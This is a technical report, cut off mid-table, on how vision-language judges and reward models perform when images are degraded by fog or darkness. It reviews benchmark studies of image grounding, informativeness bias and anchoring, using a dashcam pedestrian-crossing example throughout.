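# Reward models under visual distribution shift, and what driving perception research teaches

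## What is a learned judge of images, and what is a visual shift?

A learned judge is a trained model that scores or ranks the outputs of another system. Developers use learned judges because human graders are too slow and expensive to check a million captions, edited pictures or robot runs. When the work involves images, the judge is often a vision-language model (VLM) instructed to grade. A VLM takes images and text as input and produces text. The system being judged, called the policy, may be a chatbot that answers questions about photographs, an image generator or a robot controller. If developers train the policy on the judge's scores, the judge is a reward model, and its mistakes become part of what the policy learns.

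Visual distribution shift is a difference between the images a judge was trained and tested on and the images it receives later. Fog, darkness, heavy compression and unfamiliar cameras all produce it. Engineers who build perception systems for cars have measured its effects for years, mostly on object detectors. Few tests have been run on judges directly, so much of what we can say about judges in fog is inferred from other kinds of model. The overseer, meaning the people and tools that decide when to rely on a verdict, has to distinguish these inferences from direct test results.

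A dashcam photograph taken on a clear morning shows a person in a dark coat halfway over a pedestrian crossing on a city street, about thirty metres ahead. The policy has to determine whether a pedestrian is crossing, and it produces two candidate answers. Answer A is that someone in a dark coat is on the crossing, and answer B is that the crossing is empty. A is right, and a decent judge should prefer it. Later frames show the same street in thickening fog.

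### Forms of verdict

In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of verdict on these answers: a score for a single response (from 1 to 5 in their set-up), a preference between two responses, and a ranking of a whole batch.

A judge that grades each reasoning step within a single response is usually called a process reward model. The one in *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a comparison of reward methods for models that reason about images, marks every step true or false and averages the marks. Suppose answer A came with three steps: there is a crossing ahead, there is a figure on it, so a pedestrian is crossing. If the judge marks only the second step false, the response still scores 0.67, even though its conclusion depends on that step.

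Learned judges also differ in how they produce a judgment. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) distinguish regression-based reward models, which use a small extra layer to turn the model's internal state into a number, from prompted judges, which are ordinary VLMs asked to give a verdict in text. *BaseReward*, a study of how to build reward models, also covers critic-based designs, which write a critique before they score.

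Scalar scorers mostly learn from comparisons, since people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the image together with the question, and r(x, a) is the score of answer a. If a judge gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a person prefers A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer people chose, so it is 0.20 if they chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model to lower that penalty over many pairs. Arena, which runs public leaderboards of AI models, uses a judge like this. It trained a scalar model on millions of pairwise votes and converts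 score differences into probabilistic votes on newly released models.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that training therefore determines the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant, which may differ between prompts. Adding 3 to both scores above, for example, leaves the probability at 0.82. So if fog lowered the scores of A and B by 3 points each, the judge's preference would not change, and the raw score of a foggy frame cannot safely be compared with the raw score of a clear one.

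### What developers do with the verdicts

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) write in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that judges now filter training data, select outputs and supply reward for multimodal systems. The same change in a judge's scores has different consequences in each of these uses.

Filtering often depends on raw scores because it uses a threshold, for instance keeping every captioned image that scores above some number. The uniform 3-point fall would leave every preference unchanged, but it could still remove all the foggy images from the dataset, so the next model would be trained on fewer of them than the last one was.

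Choosing the best of several responses depends only on how the judge ranks them. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each prompt and had judges pick a winner by knockout tournament. With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a set of visual reasoning problems, rose from 32% to 45%. A uniform fall in the judge's scores would not affect this gain, but a scrambled ranking would.

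A judge's scores need particular care when they are used as rewards. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean cancels a uniform drop in scores, but dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise. For example, two answers with scores of 2.0 and 0.5 receive +1 and −1. If fog squeezed the scores to 0.31 and 0.29, a gap that might be pure noise, the answers would still receive +1 and −1, and the policy would be pushed just as strongly. This example is a calculation with hypothetical scores, not a measurement of a judge in fog.

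### Judges that never receive the image

Some judges of visual work are not given the image. In *Prioritizing the Best*, the policy being trained works with images, but two of the reward methods use gpt-oss-20b, a text model that reads only the question, the policy's reasoning and its answer. Other judges compare a response with a reference answer. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, had judges from three vendors re-grade the same five models with identical rubrics and reference answers. Claude Fable 5's three scores ranged from 30.2% to 33.8%. So a reference answer makes grading more consistent, but any error in it affects every judge that uses it.

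In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) tested two judges with and without the image and with and without a reference answer. The reference answer improved the judges' agreement with human safety ratings, but their ability to catch unsafe responses remained limited. The study concerns safety advice, which is quite different from road scenes.

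Fog affects the two kinds of judge differently. A judge that receives the image can misread it or fall back on whichever answer sounds better. A text-only judge cannot misread the fog because it does not receive the image. If someone wrote the reference answer from the clear photograph, the text-only judge still marks "yes, a pedestrian is crossing" as correct and "cannot tell" as wrong, even when the policy could only have guessed because of the fog. Without a reference, it can check only whether the response is plausible and coherent.

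### Where visual shift comes from

The simplest formal account is covariate shift. Write z for everything the judge receives (the image v, the question q and the answers a and b) and y for the right verdict. Under covariate shift

P_new(z) ≠ P_ref(z), while P_new(y | z) = P_ref(y | z).

The inputs change, and the rule that connects an input to its right verdict does not. A judge can still fail, because it learned only an approximation of that rule, and learned it from the reference inputs. It helps to split the distribution of inputs in two:

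P(z) = P(v, q) · P(a, b | v, q)

The first factor describes the pictures and questions that arrive, and the second describes what the policy produces in response to them.

Corruption changes the first factor. It is a non-adversarial degradation of a familiar scene, such as fog, blur, noise, darkness or compression, at a stated severity. Because the scene stays the same, a tester can add computed fog to a photograph and compare the judge's verdicts before and after. The image-recognition benchmark ImageNet-C is the standard example of this kind of test. Li and colleagues contrast such tests with their own perturbations, which leave the image unchanged and alter a fact in the response, such as changing a red fence in a caption to a blue one. Researchers call both kinds of change "perturbations", but a judge's success at catching the blue fence in a caption for a clean image is not evidence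 of how it performs in fog.

A new kind of scene or camera also changes the first factor, even when the picture is sharp. A fisheye lens or road markings from another country can leave all the evidence in view and still be unlike anything in the judge's training. Noe and colleagues created a mild version of this shift by replacing pictures of objects or people unfamiliar in Japan with 82 Japanese images, while keeping the questions the same. Training on more examples can teach a judge to read images from an unfamiliar lens, but it can't recover a pedestrian completely hidden by fog.

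The second factor changes when the policy changes. Hu and colleagues found that several older reward models did poorly on images from recent generators. ImageReward, which was trained on human preferences, agreed with people on 54.0% of text-to-image pairs, barely above chance, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed on 74.4%. They suggest distribution shift as one plausible explanation, since some of the older reward models were trained on the output of much earlier systems. The comparison cannot isolate that cause, because the older reward models are also built on weaker base models. Arena reports from its own service that as models improve, obvious failures become rarer and the differences left to judge become finer. A judge can therefore lose accuracy on new outputs because they look different or because the choices are harder.

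In deployment, the images and the answers often change together. Fog in a dashcam frame obscures the street for both the judge and the policy answering questions about it, so the policy's answers get worse or more hesitant at the same time. To measure fog's effect on the judge, an experimenter has to keep the answers fixed and change only the image.

Adversarial images, which are made by searching for pixel changes that fool a particular model, are a separate matter. They show more about the model's worst case than about the effects of weather, and are not discussed further here.

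### When the right verdict becomes "cannot tell"

In the crossing example, light fog fades the colours and turns the dark coat grey, but anyone who looks at the frame can still make out a person walking. The right verdict is still A, and a judge that switches to B has made an error. As the fog thickens, the figure becomes a smudge that could be a person or a signpost, and eventually that part of the frame is completely white.

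The pedestrian is still in the street, so answer A is still true, and a tester who has the clear photograph knows it. But the foggy frame contains no evidence for A or B, so the right verdict from the image alone is "cannot tell". This is consistent with covariate shift if the rule from inputs to verdicts includes "cannot tell" as an outcome. A test that fogs the photograph heavily but keeps the old label breaks that rule, because it penalises a judge for declining to guess and rewards one that guesses A. Testers need to find the severity at which the right verdict becomes "cannot tell" by showing the foggy frames to people who have not seen the clear photograph, since they cannot determine it from the judge's own difficulty.

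Most of the verdict formats described above don't allow this outcome. Yasunaga and colleagues tell judges to end by choosing A or B. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) has its judge score each response with a whole number from 1 to 10 and forbids equal scores, so the judge must pick a winner even when the image is solid white. A Bradley–Terry scorer can return a probability of 0.5, but it also returns 0.5 for two equally good answers. Arena similarly notes that a tie in human votes may mean two strong responses or two weak ones.

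One way around this is to add the missing verdict as a candidate, an answer C stating that the fog hides the crossing. The bias items in *Multimodal RewardBench* are similar. They show a person and ask, for example, whether that person is rich or poor, and the right choice is the response "unclear". Gemini 1.5 Pro picked it 94.5% of the time and LLaVA-1.5-13B, a small open model, 20.1%, far below chance. The parallel is loose, because even a sharp photograph does not show whether someone is rich, and a judge could learn to prefer "unclear" for questions about race or gender without learning anything about visibility. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) omits even this test, leaving the benchmark's safety items out of its evaluation on the grounds that "unclear" is always the right choice there.

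### How good judges are on clean images

Any loss of accuracy in fog has to be compared with accuracy in good conditions, which was modest until recently. *Multimodal RewardBench* consists of 5,211 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, so random guessing scores 50%. In early 2025 the best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72% overall. They did better on short questions about pictures (about 87%) than on detecting hateful memes (about 60%).

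Those numbers are out of date. *MSRL* (2026), which trains judges by reinforcement learning, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scores 93.0% on the short visual questions and averages 91.1% over four categories. Gemini 1.5 Pro averages about 78% over the same categories, so the gain is about 13 points. Comparing 91.1% with the older 72% would overstate it.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* is harder. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, producing mixed sequences of text and images, and reasoning about pictures. Hu and colleagues measured these averages, except for the last row, which Kumar and colleagues reported a few months later:

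| Judge | Average agreement with human preference |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.3% |
| MJ1 | 77.0% |

MJ1 is a small model, with 3 billion active parameters, that must describe the images before it scores them. On the editing task alone, *RubricRM* (2026) reports 75.4% for a judge that writes its own grading criteria. Hu and colleagues put human agreement above 90%, but part of the gap between humans and machines comes from how they built the test. They discarded pairs on which nine existing judges nearly all agreed, which lowers the machines' scores. They also discarded pairs on which the human annotators disagreed, which raises the human score.

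Newer models have not obviously closed the gap. *PixelBench* (2026) uses GPT-6 Astra to score pixel art and compares its ordering of twelve candidates with the human one. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) is 0.528, or 0.557 when the judge also receives a reference image. Ignoring ties, 0.528 means that the judge and people order about 76% of pairs the same way. Pixel art is unusual, so this result is weak evidence about photographs. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) may be more relevant to the fog case. It tests Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge of edited images and finds it weakest where the verdict depends most on how the picture looks. The model scores 0.83 on whether an edit follows the instruction, 0.60 on whether the rest of the picture stayed consistent, and 0.45 on visual quality.

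None of these benchmarks is designed to vary fog or darkness, and their makers tried to remove doubtful cases. When annotators for *Multimodal RewardBench* disagreed about whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, which the photograph did not clearly show, Yasunaga and colleagues told them to focus on objective errors. Hu and colleagues dropped pairs whose average human rating fell near the middle of the scale. These decisions are sensible for a preference benchmark, but they also exclude most frames in which a smudge might be a pedestrian.

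## Do learned judges look at the image?

Suppose a judge compares the two answers about the crossing without using the photograph. It picks answer A, because "someone in a dark coat is on the crossing" is more detailed than "the crossing is empty". It still picks A in thick fog or when the frame is solid white. A test that counts how many verdicts change in fog would give this judge a perfect score, even though the judge would also pick A for a photograph of an empty crossing.

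Robustness to fog means little without grounding, the degree to which a verdict depends on what the image shows. Researchers have tested grounding by removing the image, adding a visual error to the answer, and editing the image so that a false answer becomes true. Judges appear to rely on the image to quite different degrees depending on the test. None of the experiments below used fog or darkness, so any conclusion about the foggy crossing is an inference from them.

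### Taking the image away

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, ran judges on pairs of answers to questions about images, once with the image and once without it. Their image reliance score is the difference:

image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

Accuracy here means how often a judge picks the answer that people preferred. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark with 7,756 pairs of answers, GPT-4o scored 66.45% with the image and 65.46% without it, so the image added about 1 point. On VL-RewardBench, which includes only questions that several small models get wrong, the image raised GPT-4o's score by 3.2 points. None of the six judges compared, which Zou and colleagues call "nearly blind", gained more than about 4 points from the image on either benchmark, and LLaVA-1.6-34B scored a point higher on MLLM-as-a-Judge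 without images.

They then looked for what the judges were using instead. They had GPT-4o mark, without the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning that it went further beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts or examples. People agreed with these marks on more than 90% of a sample. As a judge, GPT-4o was right 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. The second figure is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the extra detail misled the judge on those pairs. The difference between the two figures, 59.0 points, is GPT-4o's informativeness bias. The bias was 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 29.5 for Phi-4-multimodal, a small open model.

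Length explains only part of this bias. When Zou and colleagues padded the shorter answers with repetition to nearly the same word count as the longer ones, GPT-4o's bias on the first benchmark fell to 44.6 points.

The make-up of the benchmark explains some of the low reliance score. In 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, people preferred the more informative answer. Always choosing that answer without using the image would therefore score about 68%, slightly better than GPT-4o with the image, which leaves little for the image to add. When Zou and colleagues balanced these pairs with ones where people preferred the less informative answer, the judges' accuracy dropped to around 55%. The image helped more on pairs where the more informative answer was wrong, and removing it worsened the bias toward informative answers by up to 18.6 points. This suggests that the judges used the image somewhat,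 mostly where they needed it, but still far too little.

One of their examples resembles the foggy crossing. The question asks for the name of a park. One answer gives a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench, while the other correctly says that no name is visible. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the image did not show one. "Cannot tell" is nearly always the less informative answer, so a judge biased toward informative answers would probably choose a confident description of a pedestrian over a statement that fog hides the crossing.

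Zou and colleagues' remedy, BIRCH, has the judge write a reference text before it compares the answers. The judge corrects each candidate answer against the image, for example replacing "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" if it cannot confirm the exact model, and merges the corrected answers into the reference. It then compares the original answers with that reference. BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge from 66.5% to 75.8%. A simpler version, in which the judge answered the question itself and used that answer as the reference, lowered accuracy to 65.1% because the judge rejected correct details that its answer had left out.

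BIRCH roughly doubles the time per verdict and leaves much of the problem unsolved. On the pairs where the informative answer is wrong, GPT-4o with BIRCH is right 45.3% of the time, up from 26.3% but still worse than guessing. The reference text can also contain a mistake copied from a candidate. In one failure, the judge copied "5.2 million" into it when the correct figure was 5,200 million. In fog, the judge would have to make its corrections from the same poor frame, so a pedestrian invented by one of the answers could easily end up in the reference.

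The image reliance score also has a problem, which Khanbayov and Kurban point out. It subtracts one accuracy from another, so changes in opposite directions cancel. If removing the images turned 20 verdicts out of 100 from right to wrong and 19 from wrong to right, the score would be 1 point, although the images had affected 39 verdicts. The score therefore gives only a minimum for the share of verdicts that the images affect. Khanbayov and Kurban instead counted changed verdicts, on a different task. When they replaced the image with a blank, GPT-4o changed between 35% and 95% of its verdicts, depending on the dataset. This doesn't show that GPT-4o uses images well, but it makes it hard to argue that the model ignores them.

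### Putting the error in the answer

Park and colleagues keep the image and alter the response. They take a correct answer and change a detail that can only be checked against the image, such as a colour, a count or a position, while keeping the reasoning fluent. In the crossing example, the altered answer could be "two people are on the crossing". The judge is wrong if it doesn't score the altered answer below the correct one.

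After each error, they ask the judge the visual question directly. If the judge gets that wrong too, they count the error as misperception. If it answers correctly, they count the error as anchoring on the response, because the judge could read the image but still accepted the false answer. They call both kinds of error perceptual judgment bias.

| Judge | Misperception | Anchoring | All errors |
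|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

The first two judges made more anchoring errors than misperception errors, so better visual perception alone would not have fixed them. The split is approximate because a model can answer a direct question correctly by luck, especially a yes-or-no question, and its misperception error is then counted as an anchoring error.

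Park and colleagues also made a version of each altered answer with faulty reasoning added. The untrained judges spotted the answers with both faults more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy was over 10 points lower when the only fault was visual. A benchmark whose bad answers each have several faults will therefore make judges look better grounded in the image than they are.

Perception-Judge, in the last row, is Flex-Judge after further training. Each training example has a correct answer, a visually altered one, and one with both visual and reasoning errors, and the judge has to rank them in that order. The reward is 1 for the right order and drops by a third for each swap of neighbours needed to correct the ranking, so a fully reversed order gets 0. Training used GRPO, and about 3,000 examples were enough to cut anchoring errors nearly in half.

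It is less clear that the altered answers caused the improvement. In a separate comparison with 10,000 examples per run, Park and colleagues measured how well Flex-Judge's scores correlated with human scores. The correlation was 0.404 before training, 0.454 after training on ordinary preference pairs, 0.458 after training on the altered answers with the same kind of reward, and 0.476 with the ranking reward. Training on ordinary preference pairs was therefore enough to produce most of the gain. But this comparison measures general agreement with people rather than anchoring, so the altered answers could still have helped with the errors they were designed for.

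Fog should increase misperception because less of the scene is visible. It may also increase anchoring, if a judge relies more on the response's description when the image is unclear. The two problems would need different fixes, and a plain accuracy figure on foggy images would not distinguish them.

### Editing the image so that the truth changes

Khanbayov and Kurban reverse Park and colleagues' approach by holding the text fixed and changing the picture. If someone erased the pedestrian from the clear photograph, answer B, "the crossing is empty", would become true, and a judge that had rejected B should accept it. Their own items are mostly charts, figures and maps. For example, where a line of reasoning gives a false value for a bar in a chart, they redraw the bar to match.

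Their Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is

VGS = P(verdict changes after the truth-flipping edit) − P(verdict changes after a harmless re-encoding)

A judge that ignores the image gets 0, and one that always follows the truth gets 1. The second term removes the credit a judge would get for changing its verdict whenever the image file changes.

Khanbayov and Kurban show that a score of 0.2 does not prove that a judge mostly ignores the image. Suppose that, for a given text, the image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of the relevant detail matches the text. Then an edit that leaves this reading unchanged cannot change the verdict. The reading may stay the same because the edit was too subtle for the judge to detect, or because the judge detected it but its prior expectations overrode it. In both cases, a judge that reads images can score as low as one that doesn't.

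To tell them apart, they add a detection probe that measures how often the judge, given the unedited image, scores a correct text above a copy with one visual error inserted. The two texts are equally plausible, so a judge without the image can get at most half of these comparisons right.

Now write p₁ for the probability that the judge reads the original image correctly, and p₂ for the same probability on the edited image. The judge can separate the two texts only if it reads the original correctly, so the detection rate equals p₁. With the false text held fixed, the verdict changes only if the judge reads the edited image correctly, so the rate of change after the edit equals p₂. This gives

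VGS = p₂ − (rate of change after re-encoding)

p₁ − p₂ = detection rate − VGS − (rate of change after re-encoding)

The second line is the drop in reading accuracy from the original image to the edited one, and computing it requires only data from the test.

On 100 charts, for example, the open model InternVL3-8B had a detection rate of 0.66 and a VGS of 0.29, and re-encoding never changed its verdict. By the formula, it read 66 of the original charts correctly but only 29 of the edited ones. The detection rate shows that it was reading the charts, since text alone would have got it to about 0.5, but someone who saw only the VGS might reject this judge.

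Here are the averages for all nine judges that Khanbayov and Kurban tested:

| Judge | VGS | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |

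Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest model tested, leads on both measures. VisualPRM-8B, a small model trained as a process reward model, comes second, well ahead of GPT-4o, so training specifically for judging seems to matter as well as general ability.

These averages give equal weight to four datasets with 100, 104, 16 and 22 items, so the two small datasets account for half of every average despite having only 38 of the 242 items. On the two larger datasets alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash still leads on both measures, averaging 0.58 and 0.83, ahead of VisualPRM-8B at 0.49 and 0.79.

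The derivation also assumes that a judge which misreads the original image never reads it as showing the false value in the text. That is reasonable for the height of a bar, which can be misread in many ways, but a yes-or-no detail has only one wrong value. The assumption therefore fails for half of the datasets, HallusionBench (104 items) and MathVista (16 items). It would also fail for the crossing, where a pedestrian is either there or not. For example, a judge might read the original image correctly 80% of the time and the edited image correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Its detection rate would be 0.80, but its verdict would change only when it read both images correctly (0.64) or both incorrectly (0.04), a total of 0.68. The formula would then give a miss rate of 12%, although the judge read the edited images exactly as well as the originals.

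The study's most dramatic result, which also needs careful interpretation, came from 22 maps of US states. Llama-3.2-Vision detected every inserted error but had a VGS of exactly 0. Khanbayov and Kurban present this as the clearest false alarm, and it is a false alarm. The judge did register the edits, since its average raw score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 when the map changed, but its scores rarely crossed the threshold between a favourable and an unfavourable verdict. A low VGS can therefore result from how testers convert scores into verdicts, even when the judge reads the image correctly.

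In one further experiment, larger edits did not change more verdicts for three of four judges, which suggests that the subtlety of the edits was not the problem. In another, neither measure predicted how often a judge would pick a visually wrong answer from a pool of candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest detection rate on charts (0.21) but picked wrong answers least often (11%, compared with 42% for VisualPRM-8B). Eight judges are too few to rule out a relationship, but for now an overseer who wants a judge to select answers should test it on that task.

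The detection probe looks like the more useful of the two measures for foggy images. It needs no edited image, so a tester could run it on the same degraded frames the judge will receive.

### Shortcuts that training teaches

Most of the judges so far are general models with a grading prompt. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reward models trained on human or AI preferences. They trained InternVL2-8B separately on three datasets of answer pairs about images and tested each resulting reward model on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on new pairs from the model's own training dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two.

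The images contributed little to the high figure. Removing them at test time lowered a model's score on its own dataset by 2.8 points, and removing them from both training and testing lowered it by 1.2. The answers contain enough clues for a model to predict which one people preferred, and the clues differ between datasets. In POVID, for instance, the bad answers are good answers with hallucinated details inserted, often irrelevant to the question, so a model can learn that irrelevant description marks a bad answer. The reward model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID, and a version that never received an image scored 99.5%. On one of the other datasets, the model trained with images scored 47.8%, which is worse than chance.

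POVID teaches a model to distrust extra detail, which is nearly the opposite of informativeness bias. Li and colleagues argue more broadly that a model will come to rely on whichever textual pattern works in training rather than on the image, because the textual pattern is easier to learn.

To measure how much the models relied on patterns in the text, the researchers trained a text-only version of each one and used it to sort pairs from the other datasets into those it judged correctly and those it got wrong. The models with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs their text-only versions got wrong than on the pairs they got right. If removing every image lowers accuracy by only 2.8 points on the dataset a model was trained on, there is little room for fog to lower it noticeably there, and almost any of these models would pass a fog test on that dataset.

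Their remedy uses the text-only twin during training. Each pair gets the weight

weight = L_text / (L_image + L_text)

where L_text and L_image are the training penalties of the twin and of the main model on that pair. Take the two penalties from the Bradley–Terry example, 0.20 for a good prediction and 1.70 for a bad one. If the twin does badly on a pair and the main model does well, the weight is 1.70 / 1.90, or 0.89. If it is the other way round, the weight is 0.11. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the text alone does not settle. The developers discard the twin afterwards, so the finished model costs no more to run.

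Accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the home datasets fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. Reweighting also helped when the reward models had to choose the best of 64 answers. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection, 39.9 when the standard reward model trained on the RLHF-V dataset chose the answers, and 44.5 when the reweighted version chose them.

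The shift in these experiments is mostly in how people and models wrote the answers, not in the pictures. The results are direct evidence about reward models, but not about the effects of fog.

### Reacting to an image without reading it

Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, give good reason to doubt that a judge is grounded just because its verdicts change with the image. They presented thirteen VLM judges with 200 sentences containing phrases like "kicked the bucket" and asked how literally or figuratively each phrase was used. The sentence alone determines the label, and they instructed the judges in the prompt to ignore the accompanying picture.

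Adding a picture that matched the phrase's meaning in the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. As a control, Omar and colleagues kept the picture and deleted the instruction to ignore it, which changed 11.6%. If the judges had been following what the pictures showed, the misleading pictures should have moved labels towards the meaning they showed, but only 37% of the labels that differed between the two pictures moved that way. GPT-5.2 changed the fewest labels of the thirteen judges when a picture was added, at about 10%.

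Agreement with the human labels was almost the same with no picture (54.4%), a matching picture (53.7%) and a misleading picture (54.7%). This is an example from real data of the cancellation that the image reliance score cannot detect.

Both pictures in the experiment were related to the phrase, so it did not test a wholly irrelevant image. The judges ran with their reasoning modes off, and no person labelled the same sentence twice, so there is no human rate of change for comparison. Grading idioms also differs greatly from grading road scenes. Still, the result matters for interpreting a fog experiment. If fog changes 15% of a judge's verdicts, the judge may be failing to detect the pedestrian, or its verdicts may be unstable under any change to the picture. The tester has to check whether the verdicts change in line with what is visible, for example by moving from A to "cannot tell" as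 the pedestrian disappears.

### How blind are judges now?

"Nearly blind" fairly describes some older models on some benchmarks, but it is too strong as a general claim. It can't be right for image-generation tasks, where both candidates are pictures made from the same prompt. A judge that couldn't see them could only guess, and Gemini 3 Pro did far better than that in Hu and colleagues' test. Khanbayov and Kurban's probe also suggests that the general claim is too strong, since 15 of the 18 combinations of judge and dataset on their two larger datasets had a detection rate above one half.

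Instructions can also reduce some of the remaining neglect of the image. Kumar and colleagues found that a structured prompt that makes the judge attend to the visual evidence before scoring raised accuracy by 3.8 points on image editing and 1.7 points on visual reasoning, without any training. These gains are modest, but they show that the judge could already detect some of what it was overlooking.

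*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026), the widest comparison of recent judges, tested 26 models that score a response from 1 to 10. It replaced the image with a black or unrelated one and measured the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop. A drop from 9 to 3 is 6 of the 8 available points, or 0.75. It also changed the image in ways that preserved its meaning and measured how steady the score stayed, with 1 meaning no change.

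| Judge | Fall with a black image | Fall with an unrelated image | Steadiness under harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.889 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 | 0.861 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking) | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.842 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.822 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.867 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.141 | 0.277 | 0.739 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.887 |

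The best of these judges clearly use the image. Gemini 3 Pro deducts nearly all the available points when the image is missing or wrong. Newer judges are not always better at this, though. GPT-5.1 deducts about a fifth of the points for a black image, far less than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though OpenAI's models of that generation do well on ordinary judging benchmarks.

The choice of test also affects the ranking. In Khanbayov and Kurban's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 90% of its verdicts when given a blank image and 33% when given the wrong image. In Lee and colleagues' study, with thinking on, the same model penalised an unrelated image (0.905) much more than a black one (0.556). The tasks and measures differ, so both results may be correct, but an overseer should not assume that a grounding score from one task holds for another.

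The last column of the table is the most relevant to fog. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3 Pro are almost equally steady under harmless changes, at 0.887 and 0.889. But when the image is black, one of them barely lowers its score, while the other lowers it almost as far as it can. Anyone who measured only steadiness would rate the two judges about the same.

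## What happens to a judge's scores when the image is degraded?

Even a judge that uses the photograph can give the same score in fog as in clear weather, because thick fog hides everything in the picture that would change the score. A foggy picture probably leads to a confident score through several steps, some of which have much better evidence than others.

### From a foggy picture to a confident verdict

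In a VLM, an image encoder first divides the picture into small patches and turns them into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the image's contents. The language model then processes these embeddings together with the words of the question and the answers. Fog lowers the contrast between the dark coat and the road behind it, so the encoder receives less detail.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) cites a study by Bao and colleagues of CLIP, a widely used family of image encoders. Under common corruptions, CLIP's embeddings moved closer together, both within and between classes of image, and the effect grew with severity. By the same process, the embedding of an occupied crossing should move closer to that of an empty one. A language model that learned from widely spaced embeddings may not respond to the smaller differences, even though the shrinking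 does not by itself destroy information, since halving every distance would preserve the embeddings' relative positions.

When the picture contributes less, the judge's prior expectations count for more. In an idealised form, this is Bayes' rule:

odds of A over B, given text and image = odds given the text alone × P(image | A) / P(image | B)

Suppose the text alone makes a judge favour answer A, "someone in a dark coat is on the crossing", by three to one, but the crossing is empty and answer B is correct. In clear weather, the picture might be 20 times more likely under B than under A. The odds become 3 to 20, so the judge gives A a probability of 0.13. In light fog, the picture might be only 4 times more likely under B, which raises the probability of A to 0.43. In thick fog, the picture is equally likely under both answers, so the probability of A returns to 0.75 and the judge wrongly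 picks it.

If there had been a pedestrian, the same judge would have picked A in all weather conditions and looked robust. Real judges may also weigh the evidence badly, for instance by treating a white patch of fog as a sign that the crossing is empty.

Mild degradation may not set off this process. Erol took 100 images that two small VLMs had both handled correctly and blurred them at a strength near the second of ImageNet-C's five severity levels. Each model's accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points. The experiments below use stronger degradation, but they measure answers and scores rather than embeddings, so they test the outcome of the process and not its intermediate steps.

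### Scores that hardly move

DriveBench, a benchmark of driving questions presented in 2025, shows that scores can change very little when images are degraded. Xie, Kong and colleagues, in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested twelve VLMs on clean images, on images with fifteen types of corruption, and with no image. The corruptions include fog, rain, darkness, motion blur, heavy video compression and black frames from a failed camera. The benchmark's 19,200 images come from only 200 moments of driving, each with six camera views in one clean and fifteen corrupted versions.

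The VLMs in DriveBench answer questions, so they count as policies in this report. The judge is GPT-3.5 Turbo, a text model that graded their responses. Some of its scores are below, where "corrupted" means the average over all fifteen corruptions. Behaviour questions ask how the car carrying the camera will move.

| Who answered, and what | Clean | Corrupted | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, perception | 35.37 | 35.25 | 36.48 |
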